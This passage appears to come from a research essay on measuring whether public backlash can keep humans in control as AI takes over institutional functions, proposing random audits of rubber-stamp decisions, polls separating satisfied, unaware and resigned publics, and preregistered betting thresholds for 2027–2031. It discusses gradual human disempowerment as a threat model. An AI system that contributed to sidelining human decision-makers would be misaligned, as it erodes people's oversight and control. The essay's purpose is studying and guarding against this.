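Other measures need random checks. If a fifth of an agency's "human" decisions are rubber stamps, an auditor who re-examines 20 random files has a 99% chance of picking at least one. If the auditor recognises only half the rubber stamps, the chance of catching at least one is still 88%. Agencies should publish their methods and results but not know beforehand which files or dates an auditor will choose. Campaigners also have reasons to exaggerate, so they shouldn't be the only people assessing whether their campaigns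 succeeded.

### Whether present success predicts later success

The objection that victories over weak AI may not be repeated applies to laws and union contracts as much as to reversals. A single estimate of whether backlash works is therefore misleading. It is clearer to estimate separately whether it works now and whether it would keep working:

chance of lasting success = chance it works now × chance it survives stronger AI

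If the evidence supports 80% for the first and 50% for the second, their product is 40%. Further victories over weak systems can raise the first number towards 100%, but the product cannot exceed 50% unless the second rises.

Optimists reasonably answer that some victories create lasting powers. A legal right to a human decision, or a rule that agencies keep trained staff, could still help people when AI is stronger. Researchers can also get an early preview by ranking functions by how well AI already performs compared with staff, then comparing results in the top and bottom halves. If unions keep their clauses and legislators pass binding limits about as often in the top half as in the bottom half, present success is a better guide to the future. This comparison would still not capture any new power that much stronger AI gave to governments or companies.

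### What a quiet public means

Low concern about AI could mean that people are satisfied, unaware or resigned. Polls that ask only whether people are worried cannot separate these groups, but three further questions would help.

| Group | Knows AI does the work | Wants people to do it | Thinks objecting could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Yes | No | Yes or no |
| Unaware | No | Often, once told | Yes or no |
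| Resigned | Yes | Yes | No |

Behaviour would be a check on the answers. A benefits agency could add a box to its claim form that lets people choose a human decision without losing their place in the queue. If many people who had never complained ticked it, their silence would not have meant satisfaction. Researchers could also follow towns where a project went ahead even though its opponents had won a vote. If turnout among those opponents fell at the next local election while their views stayed the same, they had probably given up. Chin and colleagues count giving up after failing at one goal as a way of losing control, even if the person could have succeeded later.

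Resignation is evidence that backlash is failing, and ignorance means that it has not really started. Satisfaction mostly leaves the question untested. It does not prove that all is well, because Kulveit and his co-authors expect early disempowerment to come with economic growth, less crime and more efficient public services, which could also keep the public content. Repeated drills matter most when people are satisfied, because they show whether people could still take a function back if they changed their minds.

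### Thresholds agreed in advance

After an ambiguous result, optimists can always say that legislators need more time, and pessimists that the real test is still to come. Researchers in other fields limit such reinterpretation by preregistration, which means publishing their hypotheses, measures and analysis before they collect data. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, define an adversarial collaboration as one in which scientists who disagree design decisive tests together. Bowes and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*. Their two preregistered studies, with 6,181 participants, tested three rival hypotheses about how political ideology relates to rigid beliefs.

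McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 US presidential election, although it was not on Gallup's latest list of voters' most important issues when he wrote. Anyone will be able to check this prediction, but it won't help settle the dispute because Duvenaud expects such elections too. The two sides need to bet on what happens after the vote.

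The following proposals, mostly for the US, are a starting point for negotiation.

| Test | Result due | Supports backlash | Counts against it | Possible collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long unannounced drills at 50 agencies | End of 2027 | 35 or more pass | 15 or fewer pass | National audit offices |
| States with a law in force that reserves a function for people, passed over company objections | End of 2029 | 8 or more | 2 or fewer | University law schools |
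| 30 union contracts with AI clauses due for renewal | End of 2030 | 20 or more keep or strengthen them | 10 or fewer do | Labour departments |
| 40 attempts, begun in 2027–2028, to remove systems that perform at least as well as staff | End of 2031 | 10 or more lasting returns to people | 5 or fewer | Universities and local newspapers |

Results between the two thresholds should leave the estimate roughly unchanged. To see why, suppose that in the last test both sides agree that 30% of attempts would succeed fully if backlash works and 10% if it fails, and that the attempts are independent.

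| Lasting returns out of 40 | Chance if backlash works | Chance if backlash fails | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 80% | 0.5% | About 160 |
| 6 to 9 | 19% | 20% | 0.9 |
| 5 or fewer | 0.9% | 79% | About 0.01 |

In practice, a ratio of 160 would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence, because one scandal or one unpopular supplier could cause many of the reversals. The agreement could therefore allow no more than three attempts involving the same supplier or national campaign. It should also name the people who will grade each attempt and specify how they will compare a system's performance with that of staff. An agency's refusal to take part in a drill should count as a failure, because otherwise the agencies with the fewest trained staff could stay out.

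Each side should also write down how far each result would change its mind. If five or fewer returns wouldn't sway optimists, or ten or more wouldn't sway pessimists, the test isn't measuring what they disagree about. The drills come first because both sides also need some early results. A test that ends in 2031 won't help anyone who expects most of the staff to be gone by 2030.

No single organisation could collect all of this. Moon and Boudreaux note that there are no widely accepted measures of lost human decision-making, and suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could include the make-up of decision-making groups in their assessments of AI risk. They also want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and critical infrastructure. Those minimums would serve as thresholds for the indicators.

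The ratios should come from people with less at stake than the two sides. The Forecasting Research Institute already questions a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters every month. It could ask them how likely each result in the table would be if backlash works and how likely if it fails, and publish their answers before the first drills begin.
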